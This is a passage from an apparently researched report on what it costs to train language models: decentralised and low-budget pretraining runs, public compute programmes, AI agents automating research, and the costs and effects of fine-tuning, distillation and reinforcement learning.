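| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.9% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 4.8% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.3% |
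| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 0.007% |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these by training compute. On average, 17 sites contributed at a time, each with at least eight B200s, and at least 70 took part over the run. Anyone with the hardware could join. A program checked whether each site's update lowered the loss, and sites earned rewards through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as much text and released in 2023. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) says that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but that it looks old-fashioned in 2026.

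Lidin and colleagues report that the sites spent 94.5% of their time computing, alternating 20 minutes of training with 70 seconds of communication. But the number of tokens each site processed in those 20 minutes implies a utilisation of only about 22% of the B200's 16-bit peak.

The 70 seconds also looks too short for the connection speeds in the paper. At the stated compression, one site's update for a 72-billion-parameter model is about 2 gigabytes. Downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second takes about 10 minutes, and uploading one at 110 megabits per second takes more than two minutes. The reported time would require connections about eight times faster, so the discrepancy may come from confusing megabits with megabytes. A group with 500-megabit connections would spend only about 60% of its time computing.

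Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B on much cheaper hardware. Over 40 days, 330 computers contributed, most with consumer GPUs, and they joined and left more than 1,200 times in total. The run was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in a data centre, and its final loss was close to that of a conventional run. No contributor held the complete model. Avraham and colleagues see this as a way for contributors to own a model jointly and earn money from it, but it also means that a university could not simply take the model away and study it.

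Orion-100B is a test of the method, not a finished model. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that 48 single A100s in five US data centres trained it at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. The developers stopped after about two days to save money. At 9,000 tokens per second, training on a trillion tokens would have taken at least three and a half years.

Another approach avoids combining updates. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a ten-week competition in 2026 in which participants separately tried to improve the current best version of an 8.6-billion-parameter model. Only 203 of 2,163 challengers succeeded, so more than 90% of attempts added nothing to the final model. The final model averaged 62.3% on 11 tests, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B. However, the developer does not document how much compute participants used or whether anyone checked the training data for test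 questions, so the result is weak evidence about cost.

All of these runs used far less compute than frontier training. Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in pooled training had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, but thought it unlikely to catch up this decade. Growth has probably slowed since. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 about 15 months earlier, or roughly 5-fold a year, no faster than frontier training.

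Pooled training could grow if enough people join. Epoch AI notes that Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once reached a speed that would provide 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A training run of that size would be large even for a well-funded start-up. Regulators would also have no single data centre to inspect, a problem that *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) examines.

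Universities could in principle pool their own clusters. Ten clusters the size of Princeton's would have 3,000 H100s, enough for 10^25 FLOP in about 110 days at 35% utilisation, or 170 days at two-thirds of that utilisation. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports many obstacles, including firewalls that block incoming connections, incompatible software, and clusters that mix several generations of chips. The researchers got around the firewalls by having every site connect outward to a central server, but they have tested the system only on models of up to about a billion parameters. Persuading ten universities to give up their clusters for four to six months may be harder than solving these technical problems.

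### Whether public money can close the gap

The main argument for public funding is that it supports research companies have little reason to do or publish. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. Researchers first credited much of its performance to its training objective, but later controlled experiments showed that they had given the objective too much credit. With more chips, academics could have run those experiments sooner. Hao and colleagues also recommend shared, affordable computing, after finding that papers with more GPUs were more likely to be accepted and cited. That correlation is weaker support for public funding, because well-equipped universities have other advantages too.

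No plausible programme can match the large labs, which is the main objection to such programmes. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $172 million, the price of 4,000 H100s, in less than two days. But this objection only applies to programmes that aim to build frontier models. In a year of continuous use at 35% utilisation, 4,000 H100s provide about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for 40 runs the size of Olmo 3's main pretraining phase. Academics could use them to repeat experiments at a scale that very few of them can reach now.

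How a programme divides its chips matters as much as how many it buys. In the US, researchers at top-tier research universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on national public resources from 2014 to 2023, according to Allen and Taufer. But if the 900 teams in the NAIRR pilot divided 4,000 H100s evenly, each would get only about four, the same number that the typical researcher had in 2024.

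## Pretraining from scratch with little money and few people

The price of pretraining a small language model has fallen quickly. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a model that one person wrote in the evenings and trained in 43 hours on rented chips. Luo, Cui and colleagues at Tsinghua University (*Puro-2B*, 2026) trained a model on consumer graphics cards for less than $7,000.

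Two start-ups have reported much larger runs. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes two runs that cost about $0.5 million and about $4 million. 字母榜's *什么？一个人就能训练大模型，指标还能硬刚K3V4？* (2026) covers Mirendil, whose first model cost under $10 million. The table also includes the teaching project nanochat and three fully open models from non-profits and public institutions. The costs for those three are what it would have cost to rent the chips at $2.74 per H100-hour.

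| Project | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat d26 | 0.56 billion | 11 billion | 4 × 10^19 | 8 H100s, 3 hours | about $70 | Level with GPT-2 (2019) |
| little-lm (Vergnes) | 3.8 billion | 65 billion | 1.5 × 10^21 | 8 B200s, 43 hours | $998 | Well above GPT-2 |
| Puro-2B | 2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.7 × 10^22 | 24, then 96 RTX 5090s, 18 days | $6,900 | Near Qwen2.5-1.5B (2024) |
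| Magic, smaller run | – | – | about 1.6 × 10^23 | GB200s | $0.5 million | Same loss as DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model |
| Olmo 3 32B, main phase | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^24 | up to 1,024 H100s, 45 days | $2.7 million | Near Qwen 3 32B after post-training |
| Magic, larger run | – | – | about 1.6 × 10^24 | GB200s | $4 million | Lower loss than the open base models tested |
| Marin's large model | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | donated chips, 3 months | $5.5 million | Pretraining due to end December 1, 2026 |
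| Mirendil-Base | 100–500 billion | – | at most 5 × 10^24 | – | under $10 million | Second of six models on code loss |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | up to 4,096 GH200s | $14 million | Covers over 1,000 languages |

Mirendil's cost includes experiments, data processing and the fees for its AI agents. The other costs cover only the run that produced the model.

### What $100 to $7,000 buys

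When Andrej Karpathy released nanochat in October 2025, Willison (2025) reported that about $100 paid for four hours on eight H100s, enough to train a model that could hold a simple conversation. Training a model slightly better than GPT-2 took 12 hours and cost about $290. By September 2026, according to Vergnes, a version of nanochat reached GPT-2's score in about three hours, which costs about $70 at the same hourly rate.

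That score is CORE, an average over 22 tests, scaled so that random guessing gives 0 and perfect answers give 1. GPT-2 scores 0.257, a nanochat model that cost about $1,000 scores 0.310, and little-lm scores 0.384. The $998 price was partly luck, because it bought 344 GPU-hours at only $2.90 per B200-hour. At the November 2026 median of $5.45 for recent chips, the same run would cost about $1,900. The run also needs a utilisation of about 54%, which is high but believable for a single server, where chips don't wait for data from other machines.

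Puro-2B used eleven times as much compute as little-lm for seven times the money. Luo and colleagues price an RTX 5090, a card for gaming computers, at about $0.31 an hour. Each card performed about 200 trillion useful operations a second, close to its 16-bit peak. It could do so only because most of the arithmetic was in 8 bits. At that speed and price, 10^25 FLOP would cost $4 million, less than a fifth of the price on H100s. Training a large model on these cards would be difficult, because each has only 32 gigabytes of memory and they lack the fast links of data-centre chips.

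Much of the remaining saving came from the order of the training text. The Puro team sorted the text within each source by quality and put the best last. Developers usually shrink each parameter update toward the end of training, which would have reduced the effect of the best text. The team instead kept the updates at a constant size in the last stretch and averaged six saved versions of the model to smooth out the noise. They estimated from a fitted cost curve that reaching the same average score on 15 tests with shuffled text would have cost 2.4 times as much, or about $16,500.

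The $6,900 excludes the other models in the collection and the small experiments the team used to choose data. It is a calculated rental cost rather than what the group paid, because an investment firm donated some of the GPUs.

Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model of this quality, is free to download. Spending $6,900 to train one from scratch gives researchers control over pretraining, so they can run experiments that finished weights don't allow. Luo and colleagues, for example, gave the sorted-text and shuffled-text models the same post-training and found that the sorted-text model kept its advantage on mathematics problems. A university group can run several such comparisons for the price of one server.

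### Fully open models at larger scale

The three fully open models in the table, Olmo 3, Marin and Apertus, each used less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Apertus, which Swiss public institutions released in 2025, used the most of the three. Its developers excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, a restriction few companies accept.

Open models can still be expensive to reproduce. Luo and colleagues estimate that pretraining OLMoE again, an earlier and smaller model from the Allen Institute, would cost $200,000. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from the company Hugging Face, they estimate $719,000, about 100 times the cost of Puro-2B. SmolLM3 is larger than Puro-2B and was trained on far more text, so efficiency explains only part of the gap.

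Marin's mixture-of-experts model has 17 times as many parameters as Olmo 3 32B but needs less arithmetic per token. Its final scores will be a good test of how far a university project can get with a few million dollars' worth of donated chips.

### Magic's claim of fifty times less compute

Magic, a start-up that wants to automate coding and AI research, reported in September 2026 that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the compute. If the result also holds for finished models, it would change what a small group can attempt far more than any discount on chips would.

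The comparison uses the loss on held-out text. Because developers split text into tokens differently, Magic measures loss per byte of text instead of per token:

Bits per byte = −(sum of the base-2 logarithms of the probabilities given to each token) ÷ number of bytes

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Magic's $0.5 million run both have a loss of 0.202 bits per byte on private code. Someone with either model could compress a 1,000-byte file of this code from 8,000 bits to about 202, because the model predicts most of it correctly. Loss is a broad measure of what a model has learned, because predicting unfamiliar code well requires knowledge of the language, the usual ways of solving a problem and the names that appeared earlier in the file.

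Magic took several precautions against a false result. The test code came from its own codebase and from private ones it had acquired from other start-ups. For other text, it used recent research papers with few citations. It removed test documents that overlapped with its training data. It also had an outside company check the rival models' scores after finding that bugs in common software for running models had distorted some of them.

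Magic trained models at four sizes, each with roughly ten times the compute of the last, and fitted a curve to their losses. The curve gives the compute Magic's method would need to reach a rival's loss, and the multiplier is the rival's compute divided by that figure. The smaller of the two expensive runs took about half of GPT-3's compute, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies that DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining took around 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The price Magic reports for the smaller run is plausible, since 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP would cost somewhat less, $300,000, at the B200 rent and utilisation assumed earlier.

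The multiplier is sensitive to small errors in the measured loss. Magic's larger run used ten times as much compute as its smaller one but lowered the loss on code only from 0.202 to 0.194, or 4%. Near that point on the curve, a 1% error in the loss changes the multiplier by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.8. An error of that size could not account for a multiplier of 50, but it would make 30 and 80 hard to tell apart.

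The choice of test text matters more. For each of three open models, the next table gives the ratio of the compute used to train it to the compute Magic's method would need to reach the same loss.

| Held-out text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Research papers, all subjects | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Computer science papers | 120 | 108 | 69 |
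| Mathematics papers | 21 | 16 | 22 |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 127 | 58 | 15 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra are almost level on code, but their multipliers on worked solutions differ by a factor of eight, probably because Nemotron trained on more text of that kind. A multiplier therefore reflects what the developers chose to teach their models as well as how efficiently they taught it. Magic chose its data for coding and AI research, and gives low priority to local news, sport and facts about notable people. DeepSeek's model has to answer questions on all of these. Some of the factor of 50 therefore comes from specialisation, so a group that wants a general assistant should expect a smaller saving.

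Some models are also more efficient than the rivals in this comparison. According to Magic, published results suggest that the newer Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, and Meta's Muse Spark 3.3 times. Dividing Magic's 31-fold advantage over Kimi K2 on code by these numbers leaves a factor of 9 to 12, in line with the "more than 10 times" in the announcement's title. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison with the large American labs' base models, because the weights are not public.

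Loss also does not measure the effects of training after pretraining, so it does not show whether a finished model can recover from its own mistakes or complete a programming task that takes hours. Magic has good evidence of a much cheaper base model for code and technical text. This does not show that it can build an agent as good as DeepSeek's for one-fiftieth of the total cost, because post-training also costs money and the saving may not apply to it.

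The $0.5 million also doesn't cover what a newcomer would have to spend to develop the method, because it is the price of the final run and excludes all the experiments. Magic began this work after training an earlier model in late 2024, and attributes its progress to tens of changes in the model's design, the training objective, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter updates) and the data. Finding these changes took close to two years. Their savings multiply, so twenty changes that each reduce compute by 20% would together reduce it by a factor of almost 90.

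### Why improvements to tiny models fail in large ones

Testing ideas on tiny models is a cheap way to look for such gains. Enthusiasts compete to train a small GPT-2-like model as fast as possible, and each attempt takes minutes. Magic found these contests useful for quick feedback, but many changes that improved tiny models did nothing for large ones.

A change that lowers loss in a small test run can raise it in a larger one. In the scaling law L = A·C^(−α) + E, L is loss, C is compute, and E is the floor that loss approaches as compute grows. A change can lower A, which reduces the loss above the floor by the same proportion at every size, but also lower α, which makes loss fall more slowly as compute grows. Suppose a change reduces the loss above the floor by 5% in a test run but lowers α from 0.10 to 0.09. The advantage disappears once compute grows about 170-fold, and beyond that the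 change makes loss higher. A test at a single size can't detect this, so developers need runs at several sizes to compare how quickly loss falls.

Tiny models also have different limits from large ones. A contest model trains so briefly that anything that speeds up early learning looks valuable, even though a run of several weeks would make up the difference without it. A small model also has too few parameters to store much of its training data, so a change that helps it use those parameters better may add little to a model with spare capacity.

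Sometimes an apparent improvement comes only from uneven tuning. The best learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, usually depends on the size of the model. If a test uses a learning rate that suits the new method but is poor for the standard one, the new method can score higher without being better. Tuning both carefully would remove the gain, as it removed most of PPO's disadvantage against GRPO in DeepSeek's comparison.

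Only larger tests offer real protection. If Magic's two smallest runs had the same price per FLOP as its $0.5 million run, they would have cost roughly $5,000 and $50,000. A university group could afford many runs of the smallest size and an occasional run of the second, but not the next size up.

### One researcher and many agents

Small research groups are also short of people. DeepSeek's V3 paper lists 139 technical authors, and few universities employ even five people who have run a large pretraining job. Mirendil set out to show that AI agents, models that can write and run code over many steps, can do most of the work of pretraining.

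字母榜 reports that one Mirendil researcher and a set of agents built Mirendil-Base, a base model for code, in three and a half months. They started from an empty repository and used general libraries such as PyTorch, but no existing pretraining framework. Agents wrote over 99% of the code, ran the experiments and diagnosed errors. The researcher decided what to try and which results to trust, and intervened at critical points. All the data was public, and the company says it used no distillation or synthetic text.

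In the company's tests, Mirendil-Base had a loss of 0.222 on code, worse than Kimi K3's 0.193 but better than GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron. The test code came from seven outside repositories that were not in the training data, according to 杨 (2026) in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*. These losses are not comparable with Magic's, because the test text is different. Kimi K3 had also been through post-training while Mirendil-Base had not, according to 字母榜. Post-training usually makes a model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so the gap between the two is probably larger than it looks.

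The model predicts code well, and one person directed its training, but it is less clear how much money the agents saved. Median pay for such work is $330,000 a year, so one researcher costs about $96,000 for three and a half months, and a team of 30 would cost $2.9 million. Replacing the team therefore saves at most $2.8 million, before subtracting the agents' fees, on a project that cost nearly $10 million. The larger benefit is that Mirendil did not have to find 30 specialists or spend years building them into a team.

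The researcher also worked at an unusually experienced and well-funded start-up. Mirendil's roughly 20 staff came from Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and one of its two founders had built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for automated AI research. The company raised $200 million in its first funding round, and AiSeek's *Mirendil Raises $1B in Series A* (2026) reports another $1 billion in November. A biology department with the same agents would have neither that money nor the experience to notice when an agent's result is wrong. Mirendil's result is evidence that agents can do the work of many people, but a group without that background would have to repeat it before it counted as evidence that agents can replace expert judgment.

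Larger models will test the approach further. According to 字母榜, in October the company was 80% of the way through training a model with between 500 billion and 2 trillion parameters, and 19% of the way through an even bigger one. At that size, an unnoticed error by an agent can waste millions of dollars.

### Whether agents help small groups more than large labs

Large labs use agents too, and Anthropic has published the most about how. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of a lab's research that AI performs, how well humans oversee the agents, and how the lab divides its compute. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the main result for August 2026.

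On a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a human only supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into several hundred categories. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was. The share of work that Claude led was below 1% in February. In August, Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but no category was fully autonomous. Since Claude rated its own contribution, the rise from February is better evidence than the exact 26%.

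On the same scale, AI probably led most of the work on Mirendil-Base. But a new project with one researcher and no existing code is much easier to hand over to AI than the work of Anthropic, which has thousands of staff, many models in service and a lot of older software. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Mirendil is ahead of Anthropic in using agents.

Whether all this speeds up progress is harder to measure. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that the real gain in productivity was unclear. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent over eleven weeks inside the company studying the question. They interviewed about fifteen people and reviewed internal data on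 test scores, compute, headcount and AI use.

METR's main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in training compute does not explain this acceleration, and METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, AI alone raises progress to about 1.7 times its old pace. Eight times as much code has therefore brought less than twice as much progress, which suggests that writing code was not the main thing holding research back.

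The estimate is uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Most of the test tasks have clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

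*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace because of AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in METR's assessment. The assessment's central estimate is close to the threshold and its interval extends well below it, so the conclusion is reasonable but not secure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to the pace rising further over the next year.

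Small groups arguably gain more from AI agents than large labs do. A large lab already employs specialists in data, chips and networking, so an agent speeds up their work. A small group often has no such specialists, and an agent can let it build a working data pipeline that it otherwise wouldn't have. Agents are also available to anyone who pays for them, unlike people who know how to train large models.

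However, a small group and a large company would save about the same share of their costs by replacing staff with agents. Staff made up about $15 million of the $38 million to $54 million estimated earlier for a group repeating DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Having one researcher instead of thirty would cut that total by 27% to 38%, before paying for the agents. Staff and other costs were 30% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025.

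Large labs gain more from agents in research, because testing ideas takes compute. Suppose agents suggest 100 promising changes to the $19 million training run used as an example earlier. Testing all of them, each with a hundredth of the run's compute, would cost another $19 million. A large lab could afford that, but a small group would have to discard nearly all of the ideas untested. Large labs can also use their own unreleased models, and they pay only the cost of running them.

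Agents will therefore probably let many more groups train a competent model, but probably won't let them catch up with the leaders. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as it would have made in about two years at the old pace, so a group that stays twelve months behind is now about twice as far behind in capability as it would have been before.

### How these projects fail

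The most visible failure is a run that becomes unstable. An unusually large update can push the parameters to values that produce even larger updates, and the loss then rises sharply and may never recover. Developers usually return to a saved version and continue with smaller updates or different data. Magic's first attempts to scale up failed in many ways, and the company had to fix its arithmetic, software and settings before it could work on efficiency. Rounding errors are a common cause of instability, so a group that trains in 8 bits to save money should first check on a shorter run that the loss is the same as in higher-precision training.

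Bugs that don't stop a training run can be worse than those that do. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes one in a small mixture-of-experts model. The router scores the experts, picks the best and rescales the chosen scores so that they add up to 1. If it picks only one expert, the rescaled score is always 1. Changing the router's parameters then has no effect on the loss, so training never improves them, and the router keeps sending tokens to experts more or less at random. The rest of the model still learns and the loss falls, so nothing looks wrong. The fix is to train with two experts per token, even if the finished model will use only one.

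An agent could easily write code with this fault, and a researcher who looks only at the loss curve would miss it. Vergnes found that clean, interchangeable software components were worth the effort as soon as something went wrong, because they make it easy to swap one part at a time and find the cause. Such components matter even more in a project where agents write nearly everything.

Small tests cannot fully rule out bad settings, so some mistakes show up only in the expensive run. A learning rate that is slightly too high may be harmless in a $5,000 run and ruin one that costs $500,000. One that is too low leaves the finished model worse than it should be, and the team may never learn why. Teams usually run small tests at several sizes to fit a rule for how each important setting should change with scale, then check the rule on an intermediate run before starting the large one. A group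 that skips the intermediate run to save 10% of its budget risks spending the rest on a run with the wrong settings.

Training data can be too narrow for a model's intended use. Concentrating on code makes sense for Magic and Mirendil, whose customers are programmers and researchers, but the same model may know little law or medicine. The danger is greatest when a team chooses its data using the same tests it later reports, because the scores rise while gaps in the model's knowledge go unnoticed. Magic looks for such gaps by measuring loss in 167 domains, including ones it cares little about, which takes little compute.

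Many projects also stop before post-training, which leaves them with a base model that few people will use. Mirendil had only begun post-training when it announced its model. A small group should budget for this stage from the start.

Some models should never have been trained. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a typical case, in which a team gets 100 H100s for three months, picks a model size arbitrarily and starts training. Six months later the model sits unused "because nobody ever asked why". Renting those chips for three months would cost about $590,000, and they could perform 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, more compute than Magic used to match DeepSeek's base model on code. Before spending that much, a team should find out whether prompting or further training an existing model would meet its needs.

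## Starting from an existing model

A group that starts from an open-weight model pays nothing for pretraining, only for the training it adds. In early 2025, academic teams spent about $20 to $450 on this added training. Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in AI agents, probably spent tens of millions of dollars on it in 2026.

### Fine-tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning

The three main methods differ in where the training answers come from. In supervised fine-tuning, the group collects them. In distillation, a stronger model, called the teacher, usually generates them. A group that has the teacher's weights can also train its model to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone. In reinforcement learning, the answers are the model's own best attempts.

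| Method | What the group supplies | A documented run | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 27-billion-parameter model, 58 hours on one H800 | Finding enough good examples |
| Distillation | Questions and a stronger model to answer them | 32-billion-parameter model, 7 H100-hours | Removing the teacher's mistakes and keeping to its terms of use |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems and a program that scores attempts | 8-billion-parameter model, 100,000 GPU-hours | Keeping training stable and catching models that cheat |

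Fine-tuning needs little hardware. *LazyTrain* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned the 27-billion-parameter model in the table on a single H800 GPU. It kept the parameters in the server's main memory and moved them through the GPU one layer at a time. The run covered about 280 million tokens at 1,361 tokens per second, which takes 58 hours and costs about $160 at $2.74 per GPU-hour. An RTX 3090, an older gaming card, would need about 19 days.

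The same method used 362 gigabytes of main memory, or about 13 bytes per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 13 terabytes. Storing it at 8 bits per parameter would alone fill the memory of 13 H100s. An academic with four GPUs can therefore fine-tune a mid-sized open-weight model, but not the strongest ones.

### Cheap reasoning models in early 2025

Three projects from January and February 2025 are the usual examples of cheap imitations of R1, although only TinyZero used R1's method.

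| Project | Starting model | Added training | Cost of added training | AIME 2024 score, before and after | Estimated cost of pretraining the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 answers from Google's Gemini | about $19 | 26.7%, 56.7% | $7.6 million |
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 answers from QwQ | about $450 | 16.7%, 43.3% | $7.6 million |
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | Reinforcement learning on two kinds of puzzle | under $30 | not reported | $0.7 million |

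*s1* (2025) describes 26 minutes of training on 16 H100s, or about 7 GPU-hours. Willison repeated a cost estimate of $6, but that assumes H100s rent for less than $1 an hour, and $19 is more realistic. The model scored 56.7% on AIME, well below R1's 79.8%.

Sky-T1, a model from the NovaSky team at UC Berkeley, came out shortly before R1 and imitated o1-preview, the first version of OpenAI's o1. According to NovaSky's *Sky-T1*, the training answers came from QwQ, an open-weight reasoning model. The team discarded the wrong answers, had another model tidy the rest, and trained on them for 19 hours using 8 H100s. Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Announces Sky-T1-32B Open Source AI Model* (2025) reported that Sky-T1 outperformed o1, but NovaSky's own figures compare it with o1-preview. Sky-T1 solved one more of the 30 AIME problems than o1-preview and scored 18 percentage points lower on GPQA.

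AIME has only 30 problems, so it is also easy to read too much into the scores. Both teams started from the same model, yet it solved 8 problems in the s1 team's test and 5 in NovaSky's. The way a team runs the test can evidently change the score by three problems. The gains of nine problems for s1 and eight for Sky-T1 are large enough to be real, but we can't tell from them which recipe is better.

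*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to multiplication and to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Its 3-billion-parameter model learned to search for solutions and check its own work, but a half-billion-parameter version failed to learn. NovaSky also saw little improvement in smaller models, with a 14-billion-parameter one rising only from 42.6% to 46.3% on a coding test.

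These methods therefore depend on a capable starting model, which is the largest cost missing from their prices. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's Qwen team pretrained on 18 trillion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model:

- 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP
- At 35% utilisation, this takes 2.8 million H100-hours.
- At $2.74 per GPU-hour, it costs $7.6 million.

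The s1 team's training used about one 400,000th as many GPU-hours. Its $19 price also leaves out the cost of developing Gemini and the work of choosing the best 1,000 examples from about 56,000. That is still the right price for the final run for someone improving a free model, but it is very little help in estimating the cost of creating a reasoning model from scratch.

### Whether post-training adds ability

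A thousand fine-tuning examples seem too few to teach a model mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the s1 result as evidence that the ability to reason is already in the pretrained weights and that fine-tuning only brings it out. If reinforcement learning also only brings out existing abilities, the base model a group chooses limits what its finished model can do.

Researchers test this by letting models try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A base model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts has some ability to solve it but is very unreliable.

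*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained further with reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Some of those successes could have been lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems they checked.

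Later tests on small models gave mostly similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the token choices behind a gain from reinforcement learning, which had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the answers but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain without any other substitutions.

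Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can add ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports higher scores even when the model gets 256 attempts at each problem. The method finds problems at the edge of what the model can solve and gives it a teacher's guidance on them before reinforcement learning, so some of the new ability may come from the teacher. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) offers better evidence on reinforcement learning alone. Its coding model's average score and its best score over several attempts both improved during training. However, Cursor ran the test itself, partly on its own benchmark.

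*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests how both sets of results could be right. Training makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, and may also teach it to solve slightly harder ones. Most of the negative results come from short runs on small models, while Cursor trained a trillion-parameter model on long coding tasks.

An increase in reliability is still valuable to a small group. Sampling the base model 256 times to get the same success rate costs 256 times as much per question, and works only if something can pick out the right answer. Before paying for reinforcement learning, the group should check that its candidate base model sometimes solves the problems it cares about. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this check takes about 18 GPU-hours at 10% utilisation, or $50, with 64 attempts at each of 200 problems and 8,000 tokens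 per attempt.

### What reinforcement learning costs at scale

The first reasoning models needed very little reinforcement learning compared with their pretraining. *How well does RL scale* argues that much of their improvement came from learning to use longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one example. Developers who improve a model this way spend less on training but more on each answer.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study what happens as reinforcement learning runs get longer, which would cost $1.1 million at $2.74 per GPU-hour. The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, or $274,000, on a model with only 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek had used about as many GPU-hours for R1-Zero, a far larger model.

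They found that the model's score on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives as:

Score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. If B is 1, the model reaches 75% of the possible gain at three times C_mid and 90% at nine times. The second tripling takes three times as much additional compute as the first and adds 15% of the possible gain instead of 25%.

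A group can use this curve to decide when to stop training. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first half of their 100,000-GPU-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. They also found that a larger mixture-of-experts model matched the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Starting from a stronger model can therefore save more money on compute than the extra memory costs.

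### Cursor's coding models

Cursor is the best-documented example of a company building a product this way. For Composer 2, released in March 2026, it started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor first continued pretraining on text that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks performed in the same software its customers use.

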